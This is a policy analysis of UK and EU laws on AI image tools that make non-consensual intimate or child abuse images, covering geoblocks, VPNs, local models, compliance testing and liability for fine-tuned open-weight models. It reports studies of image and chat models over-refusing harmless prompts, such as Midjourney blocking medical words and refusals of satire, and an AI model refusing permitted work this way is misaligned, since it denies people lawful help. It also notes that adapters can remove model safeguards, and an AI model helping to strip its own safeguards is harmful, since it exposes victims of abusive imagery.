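A hub that stores such a file for a user commits no offence if it did not know what the file was at upload and, once it knows, promptly removes the file or disables access to it. The Act does not specify whether blocking British visitors counts as disabling access. If blocking them is enough, a hub could leave the file available to everyone else, including British users with a VPN.

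This protection covers storing files. A hub that also runs the adapter in its own image generator does more than store it, so it would probably need to rely on the reasonable-steps defence.

### The stricter rule for child abuse images

Another section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for producing child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Making or possessing the images was already illegal. But existing law did not cover models fine-tuned to produce them, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026).

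The offence covers possession, so it applies to a file on a home computer even if nobody has used the file to make a picture. A person has a defence if they were sent the file without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no cause to suspect what it was. A general-purpose model isn't illegal to own merely because somebody could misuse it, since the offence covers only tools made or adapted for this use. Hubs have the same protection as under the intimate-image offence.

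The offence will cover the whole UK, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. It had no start date by late August 2026, when *Part 5 Sexual offences and offenders*, in the official online text of the Act, still marked it as prospective.

Developers have had a related problem with testing, because checking whether a model can produce illegal images may involve producing one. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announced a measure to let organisations test for this safely and check models' protections against non-consensual intimate images. Such tests could help a developer show that it took reasonable steps before releasing a model.

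### The EU ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the EU's ban to the AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate or sexually explicit material, or child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell such systems, put them into service or use them in the EU. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, The Brussels Times reports.

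The ban is stricter on providers, who put a system on the market, than on deployers, who use one in their work. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a provider can break the ban if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result and the system lacks adequate technical safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using the system specifically to make such material. An advertising agency that runs a general image model for product pictures is therefore not liable just because an employee could misuse it.

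The EU's test for providers is broader than the British one. A general-purpose chatbot that undresses people in images on request could break the EU ban because its safeguards are poor, even if no reasonable person would call it an undressing tool.

This test is hard to apply to open-weight models. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but its prohibitions still apply to them. The Act also treats a model as one component of an AI system, so a file of weights may not count as a system until somebody adds software to run it. If a model produces prohibited images only after further training, its developer could argue that the safeguards were adequate at release. Critics could reply that the safeguards' removal was predictable, because people had removed such safeguards many times before.

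The European Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines about how the ban applies, and the final version may settle some of these points.

| Law | General-purpose open-weight model | Specialised fine-tune | Hub that stores the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence on intimate-image tools | Probably outside, unless a reasonable person would think the supplier offers it for this use | Covers people who make, adapt or supply it | No offence if it did not know and acts promptly once it does |
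| UK offence on child abuse image tools | Outside, unless someone made or adapted it for this use | Also covers people who possess it | The same protection |
| EU ban | Depends on how foreseeable the images are and how good the safeguards are | Probably covered once it is part of a working system | Not obviously a provider, but may have duties under the Digital Services Act |

The EU ban doesn't directly cover a person who makes pictures at home, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. National criminal law has to deal with that person. The Act does cover foreign providers if people use their systems' output in the EU, so a provider that blocks the EU might still have to argue that it isn't responsible for visitors who use a VPN.

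### Chatbots that fall between the laws

Some stand-alone chatbots remain outside the Online Safety Act, as the Grok case showed. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists a power for ministers to bring these chatbots under it by regulation. Stephenson Harwood notes that the power covers any internet service that can produce AI-generated content. Ministers could use it to require hosted image generators to reduce the risk of illegal pictures, but a model running offline is not an internet service.

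In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The government preferred regulation, and its factsheet lists no such offence.

As proposed, the regulation-making power let ministers amend any provision of the Online Safety Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content. They could respond quickly to another case like Grok, but Parliament would have less chance to amend the new rules than it would with a bill. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* quotes a critic who objected to the use of such "wide-ranging powers".

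### Companies between the maker and the viewer

Intermediaries can act on a picture only after it leaves the maker's computer, but by then how or where the person made it no longer matters. The Crime and Policing Act requires social networks and other user-to-user services to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report. Search services must stop people from encountering it through their results within the same time. Osborne Clarke adds that failing to follow an Ofcom decision requiring such a removal is a crime.

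The same Act makes creating and requesting intimate images "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explains that platforms must then take steps to keep users from encountering the content, which goes further than their duties on other illegal material.

The government must also designate a register of known intimate images, which services could use to recognise copies. The register helps people whose pictures are spreading from site to site. It is less useful against someone with a local model, who can make a new picture of the same person that won't match anything on it.

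On the first day of the EU ban, the European Commission used its powers under the Digital Services Act to question companies that help people find undressing apps. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading. Removing an app from the main stores makes it harder to find, especially on phones, but has little effect on someone who already runs image software on a home computer.

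Internet providers do not commit an offence under the British tool bans by carrying a user's data. Payment companies have no general duty to police image tools, although pressure from card processors affected Civitai's worldwide rules more than any British law did. A court can order either kind of company to act against a particular service.

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court for two kinds of order. One requires companies that support a service, such as payment firms and search engines, to stop supporting it. The other requires internet providers or app stores to restrict access to it. For both, Ofcom normally has to show that the service's provider has broken an enforceable duty and is still breaking it. It usually also has to show that the service's provider has ignored an Ofcom decision or would be likely to ignore one. If the risk of harm is serious enough, Ofcom can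 go to court without issuing a decision first.

To get an order against internet providers or app stores, Ofcom must also show that cutting off the service's support, such as card payments, has failed to prevent significant harm or probably would fail. These conditions make blocking a late step, and they exclude services that have no duties under the Act, which may include a developer's own download page. Users can get round a court-ordered block with a VPN, but that doesn't restore the service's card payments.

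### Should the law restrict VPNs?

The British government considered restricting VPNs as part of its plan to keep under-16s off social media, but decided against it in July 2026. In *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan*, Stan (2026) attributes the decision to the government's own research, which he reports as finding that children used VPNs for privacy rather than to get round age checks. This slightly overstates the finding, since some children in the BMG survey did give reaching restricted sites as a reason, though privacy was the more common answer.

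The government has since looked at weaker measures. In evidence published on 24 November, its culture department told a House of Lords committee that it was "exploring potential options such as verification through a credit card" for VPN users but "not pursuing age restrictions", according to Phelps in *UK government says it is exploring credit card checks for VPN users*. Phelps writes for Rebel News, a partisan outlet that opposes such checks, but he quotes the evidence directly. Only adults can get a credit card in Britain, so requiring VPN companies to check cards would be much like an age restriction.

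Phelps objects that a card check would attach a real name and bank details to people who use a VPN for anonymity. That could matter to a journalist's source or somebody hiding from an abusive partner, even if no government asked for the records. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, objects more broadly to age checks for social media, calling them "a national ID system by the back door" in a statement quoted by Cybernews' *UK social media ban could expand online age checks*. It fears they will end online anonymity and restrict free speech.

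Ofcom replies that companies can check ages in ways that protect privacy and comply with data-protection law. The Information Commissioner's Office agrees that age checks have a role, as long as companies keep people's information safe. Ofcom's chief executive compares the checks to alcohol laws, which reduce underage drinking without ending it. That comparison is relevant to the complaint that some children will get past the checks, but not to the complaint about anonymity, because a shop assistant who looks at a driving licence usually keeps no copy.

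Age checks on VPN users would do little to enforce rules on intimate images, whatever their merits for protecting children. An adult who wants to make a fake nude image of a colleague would pass the check with a credit card. The record of the check might deter some people or help police trace them later, but all other VPN users would lose some privacy too. The checks also wouldn't affect anyone who runs a model locally, because they don't need a VPN.

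### Checks on the device

A phone or computer can also check its owner's age once, then send each app or website a signal showing only whether the owner is an adult. This works through a VPN because the signal doesn't depend on an IP address, and the owner doesn't have to send identity documents to dozens of sites. But it gives the device's maker more control over what people can open, and it can shut out adults who have no accepted proof of age.

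A device check of this kind would show whether a user is 18 or over, but not whether they are in England. It could keep children from using a hosted generator that makes sexual pictures, but adults in any country would pass. It would affect local use only if the image software used the device's age check, and users can choose software that doesn't.

| Measure and status | Hosted use | Hosted use through a VPN | Local use |
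|---|---|---|---|
| Offences of creating and requesting intimate images: England and Wales, since 6 February 2026 | Apply to the user | Still apply, but the user may be harder to trace | Creating applies once a picture exists; requesting probably does not |
| UK offence on intimate-image tools: since 29 June 2026 | Applies to the supplier | Same | Applies to people who make, adapt or supply a tool, but not to people who only download one |
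| UK offence on child abuse image tools: passed, with no start date by late August 2026 | Will apply to the supplier | Same | Will also apply to people who possess a tool |
| UK power over AI chatbots: passed in April 2026, needs regulations | Could create duties for the provider | Could create duties, but the provider may not know the user is in the UK | No effect |
| EU ban: since 2 December 2026 | Applies to providers and to businesses that use a system for this purpose | Applies, but the effect of a geoblock is unclear | May apply to whoever supplied the system, but not to private users |
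| UK 48-hour removal duty: passed in April 2026 | Applies once someone shares the picture | Same | Same |
| Court orders under the Online Safety Act: available now | Can cut off a regulated service's payments or access | A VPN gets round an access block but does not restore payments | No effect on files already downloaded |
| Card checks for UK VPN users: under discussion | No effect | Could link the user to a name | No effect |
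| Age checks on the device | Can keep children out | Still work | Work only if the software asks for the result |

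## What can a developer truthfully claim about compliance in a given country?

A developer that offers an image model in Britain will eventually have to tell customers, users or Ofcom that it follows British law. That claim can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may do little to support the others.

### Four claims that sound alike

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Effect of a VPN | Effect of a downloaded copy |
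|---|---|---|---|
| "Our service blocks British addresses" | Tests from British connections on every website, app and API the company runs | None, because the VPN's address is foreign | None, because the claim concerns only the service |
| "People in Britain cannot get this output" | A count of people in Britain who still get it by any route | One success makes it false | One success makes it false |
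| "We meet our legal duties in Britain" | A list of the duties that apply, and records of how the company meets each one | Depends on what the law requires | Depends on whether the law gives duties to people who publish models |
| "The model itself complies with British law" | Usually none would be enough, because legality depends on facts outside the model | The same model can now serve a British user under another country's rule | The user can remove the safeguards |

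The claim about addresses is the narrowest and the easiest to prove. It stays true even if thousands of people use VPNs, but a forgotten web address or an old log-in route can make it false, as in the suicide forum case. Companies often word it as a claim about people. Civitai announced that British users would lose access to its site, although it could only block visitors whose IP addresses appeared to be British.

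A developer needs legal advice as well as test results to claim that it meets its legal duties. Ofcom has closed cases against services whose blocks could be bypassed with a VPN, so a provider may satisfy the regulator without keeping everyone out. But Fapello's provider blocked British IP addresses and was still fined for the months when it had neither a block nor age checks.

The claim that a model complies with a country's law usually makes little sense. In England, for example, whether an intimate image is legal depends partly on consent, which no developer can build into the weights. The model may also assume the wrong country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that chatbots infer the user's jurisdiction partly from the language of the question, and can give a fluent, plausible answer based on the wrong one. The claim makes the most sense under the EU's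 ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images, because that ban depends partly on a system's safeguards. Even then, the developer could only claim that a particular system with particular filters complied on the day somebody tested it.

A model's explanation of its own refusal is also poor evidence. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, includes a request for a protest flyer about the King of Thailand. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused and cited lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to a monarch. The request came from an address in Australia, where Thai law doesn't apply. The Board warns that such explanations don't reliably show why a model refused.

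### How many people would still get the picture?

Suppose *N* people in a country want an output that a hosted service refuses there. A share *l* of them use a local model. Of the rest, a share *v* use a VPN, and the service detects a share *d* of those VPN users. The number who succeed is

*N*[*l* + (1 − *l*)*v*(1 − *d*)].

In an invented example, *N* = 1,000, *l* = 0.10, *v* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.5. One hundred people use a local model. Of the other 900, 45 use a VPN, and the service misses half of them, or 22.5 on average. Adding the 100 local users gives a total of 122.5. With no VPN detection the total would be 145, and with perfect detection it would still be 100, because VPN detection doesn't affect people who use local models.

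On these numbers, the service could truthfully say that most people in the country who wanted the output did not get it. Even with a perfect detector, it could not truthfully claim that the output is unavailable there.

The share of VPN use that real services detect may be closer to zero than to half. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult websites with two commercial VPN services, and only one site appeared to detect the VPNs.

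The formula also assumes that the service's filter never fails, that a local model always produces the picture, that every undetected VPN user appears to be in a permissive country, and that people give up after a refusal. The assumption about the filter matters most in the example, where 855 people use neither a VPN nor a local model. If the filter misses one forbidden request in ten, about 85 of them get the picture with their real location showing, almost four times as many as get it through an undetected VPN. A company with those numbers should improve its filter before it buys a better VPN detector.

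Repeated attempts also change the result. If a detector has an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, only one in eight people who try three times will be caught every time. In the formula, *d* should be the share of people the service stops for good, which may be much lower than the detection rate a vendor advertises.

The shares also can't come from surveys of the general public, because someone set on making a nude picture of a colleague has more reason than most VPN users to learn new tools and keep trying. If 30% of such people used a local model and 60% of the rest used a VPN, again with half of the VPN users detected, 510 of 1,000 would succeed. Perfect detection would cut that to 300 only if none of the blocked VPN users switched to a local model. Some probably would, so *l* would rise as *d* did.

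### What would a sound test look like?

A tester would send one fixed set of requests from ordinary home connections in several countries, some where the rule applies and some where it doesn't, then repeat the requests from the restricted countries through a VPN. New and existing accounts need separate tests because a service may check location only at sign-up. Each request needs several attempts because the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and an image on another.

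As in the Grok case, a forbidden picture may come from a location error or a filter failure, so the tester should count the two separately. The test should also include lawful requests, because otherwise a service that refused everything would get a perfect score.

No published audit seems to have done all of this for an image generator, but several have done parts of it, mostly with text. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison by user location. The researchers tested 15 language models using 1,118 sensitive questions and statements translated into 13 languages. They queried the hosted models through VPN servers in 12 countries and ran the open-weight models on their own computers. They collected more than 700,000 replies and counted both outright refusals and softer responses, such as evasive or incomplete answers, as moderated.

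Replies to the Russian server had the highest moderation rate, 33.0%, compared with an average of 29.8%. But only three of the eight hosted models were available in Russia. They included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest overall moderation rate of any model in the study, but not GPT-4.1, which had the lowest. The Russian figure may therefore partly reflect which companies served Russia.

Comparing the same model across countries avoids that problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of the material on German politics when requests came through India, about 35% through Germany and 29% through Brazil. The gap between India and Brazil is statistically significant, but it is hard to think of an Indian law that would explain it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not repeat each query, so a temporary change in the service could look like an effect of location.

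A tester can also change the wrong location signal. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini 300 questions on everyday commercial topics, such as where to find a plumber. They varied the location an app declares to ChatGPT separately from the location of the network connection, and collected 31,200 answers. They measured which websites the answers cited rather than refusal rates, but the design would also work well for measuring refusals.

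The study sent every request twice under identical conditions to measure how much the answers varied by chance. Its index is the overlap in cited websites between identical requests minus the overlap between requests from different places, so zero means that location has no effect beyond chance. When the network connection moved to another country, Gemini's index was 0.43 for questions about something nearby and 0.23 for questions unrelated to place. ChatGPT's was between 0.00 and 0.01. ChatGPT's answers did change with the declared location, down to the city. In a pilot test, declared coordinates had no effect on Gemini.

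A tester who only switched a VPN on and off would have concluded that ChatGPT's answers didn't depend on location. Chen and Koudas repeated the network test from the same connection three days later and found little change, so the passage of time probably didn't cause Gemini's differences. But they tested small models through the companies' APIs, and the consumer apps may behave differently.

A company's safeguards can vary widely between its products and between languages. AI Forensics' *Chatbots*, an audit of chatbot answers about the 2024 European and American elections, found that safeguards in Gemini's web version were absent from its API, and that Microsoft's Copilot blocked 90% of prompts about the EU election in English but only 28% in German. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), who describe the audit, covered ten languages. A company that tested its British rule only in English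 on its own website would know little about whether the rule works for someone in Leeds who writes in Polish and uses an app built on the API.

Testers of image generators can also mistake the effect of a prompt's language for the effect of the user's location. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused 72% of political prompts in the test's Chinese setting, 50% in the Russian one and under 17% in English-speaking ones. Each setting combined a language with a country, so these figures are not evidence that the service responded to users' locations. A test of a region-specific output rule should use the same prompts, in the same language, from every country.

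Another image test shows why testers should count filter failures as well as refusals. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) measured how often models refused to draw protected characters, logos and celebrities, and how often those subjects appeared in the pictures. Models refused requests for popular subjects 1.2 times as often as requests for less popular ones, which on its own would suggest that popular subjects were slightly better protected. But popular subjects also appeared in the pictures 1.7 times as often.

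Any test result also goes out of date. Companies change their moderation policies often and without much explanation, so Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that tracks refusals on more than 400 social issues over time (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*). A compliance claim should therefore include the test date.

### What do developers promise?

*Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues what AI companies document about their controls, reports that OpenAI restricts access to its services to a list of supported countries. Independent evidence supports this claim about where the service is available. When Lipphardt and colleagues sent requests to OpenAI's models through VPN servers in China, Cuba, Iran and Russia, they got a message that the company did not serve the country. Only the servers had to be in those countries, so the test also shows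 that the block depended on the IP address rather than the user's location. It therefore supports a claim that OpenAI blocks addresses from Cuba, but not that people in Cuba cannot use its models.

Anthropic documents a setting that lets business customers choose whether a model processes their requests in the United States or anywhere in the world. The setting controls where the computer doing the work is located, which may help with laws on where data can go. It supports none of the four claims about outputs, because processing a London request in the United States doesn't change where the request came from.

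Black Forest Labs says it filtered FLUX.2 klein's training data, which is a claim about how it made the model. The claim could be evidence that the company took reasonable steps, but it is not a promise about compliance in any particular country or about what the model can generate after further training.

Many companies also tell users to obey local law. The Oversight Board found this instruction in the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and OpenAI. It may matter in a dispute over liability, but it isn't evidence of how often a service produces something illegal. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of the terms of generative AI services, sensibly separates three questions: whether a service restricts use to certain places, whether the user's location affects which laws apply, and who takes responsibility for the output.

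X's promise to block certain Grok pictures "where it's illegal" is harder to check than any of these, because X did not list the countries.

A more useful statement might read, with invented figures: "On 1 November we sent 500 prohibited requests to our app and API from British home connections. Our service fulfilled 12. We apply this rule by IP address and do not detect every VPN. These results do not cover people who run our published weights." A regulator could check these results, and a customer could decide whether 12 failures in 500 was good enough.

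### Who is responsible for a modified model?

The developer of an open-weight model can identify the exact files it released by their hashes, describe the filter it supplied with them and report how the release performed in a test. Once a user loads an adapter or trains the weights further, those results no longer describe the model in use. Even unchanged weights can behave differently in another setting. Lipphardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 gave evasive or incomplete replies 26.8% of the time through the company's API and 23.2% when they ran it themselves.

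The EU's AI Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025 on who counts as such a provider, an image generator can be a general-purpose model if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations.

If the original developer trains its model further, the result counts as the same model and the developer remains responsible for it, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Anyone else who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The guidelines' main test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. According to Freshfields, if the modifier can't find or estimate the original's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and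 a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

Training an adapter on one person's face takes far less computation than this. Hawkins and colleagues reported 15 minutes of training, which is about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations on a card that performs 100 trillion operations a second, or roughly 1/370,000 of the lower threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases.

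A modifier who crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the modifier must document the change, summarise the added training data and have a copyright policy for it. Anyone who modifies a model with systemic risk takes on all the duties for that category, including notifying the Commission. The original developer still has duties too, and the law firm Slaughter and May points out that both may have to comply at once.

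Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, the original developer is responsible for the model it released, and the maker of a typical adapter has no duties. A developer could therefore truthfully claim to meet these rules even while strangers' adapters turned its model into an undressing tool. The claim would cover only this part of the Act, and duties such as documentation and a copyright policy don't make a model refuse anything. The EU ban and national criminal law may still apply to whoever supplies or uses the adapter.

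PPC Land reports that a model's developer keeps its duties under the EU rules when another company builds the model into a system and sells it in the EU, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution there. A territorial licence such as Tencent's may therefore help a developer avoid those duties, even though it can't stop anyone in the EU from running the model.

### Would one worldwide rule be better?

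A provider could avoid most of these difficulties by applying the strictest country's rule to everyone. Users would then gain nothing on that service by using a VPN. In the worked example, the number who succeed would fall from 122.5 to the 100 who run models locally, the same result as perfect VPN detection. The provider also wouldn't have to collect evidence of anyone's location. Like X's worldwide limit on editing, the rule would protect the people shown in images from users in every country. Two of the 154 sites in *X-rated Compliance Theater* already applied their age checks in every country tested.

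A worldwide ban also restricts people whose own law permits the banned images. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) reported that in 2022 the image generator Midjourney barred all its users from making pictures of Xi, the only world leader it treated this way. Its founder, David Holz, wrote that he wanted to "minimize drama" and that satire could endanger access to the service for people in China. Keeping that access benefits Chinese users who want to make other images, but the ban also prevents American cartoonists from using Midjourney for lawful satire of Xi because of the political climate in another country. McLaughlin's *Midjourney CEO Says ‘Political Satire In China Is Pretty Not Okay’* objected that the company was enforcing China's restrictions on people they didn't legally bind.

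In March 2026, the Oversight Board sent requests from Australia to ten language models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. The models refused 14% of requests about five places that tolerate such criticism and 34% of requests about five that punish it. Gemini 3 Pro made all five requested flyers against King Charles but refused four of five against the King of Thailand. The Board could not tell whether companies had intended this difference or whether it came from the training data. An Australian user lost much the same speech as if Thai law had been applied worldwide, though the test does not show that anyone had adopted such a rule.

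Filters also tend to block more than the rule requires. In 2023 Midjourney blocked "placenta", "cervix" and other words for the reproductive system to try to prevent shocking pictures, according to MIT Technology Review (2023). This made it less useful for a midwife preparing a leaflet. *OVERT* (2025) tested five image models and found a strong correlation (0.898, where 1 is perfect) between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. Newer filters may do better, but where the correlation holds, a provider that applies a strict British filter worldwide will also refuse more harmless prompts in other countries.

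A worldwide rule may carry its own legal risk in the United States. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, wrote to technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy a foreign government could be an unfair or deceptive practice. He named the UK's Online Safety Act as one source of pressure, and added that failing to disclose the foreign pressure prominently could further deceive consumers. The letter is a warning, not a ruling, and it would be an awkward basis for challenging a ban on non-consensual intimate images, since US federal law already punishes many people who publish them.

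The case for a worldwide rule therefore depends on what the rule forbids. Intimate pictures of real people who have not consented harm the victim wherever the user is, and a worldwide ban on them would deprive few people in other countries of anything worth protecting. But a service that can't verify consent may also refuse a swimwear designer who wants to edit pictures of herself.

For political satire, by contrast, a geoblock is better than a worldwide ban, which would take lawful speech from everyone to satisfy the most restrictive government. The Oversight Board notes that social media companies have sometimes responded to such governments by geoblocking material, which keeps it available in other countries. Some people will get past a geoblock with a VPN too, but most of them are making satire that would be legal in Australia.
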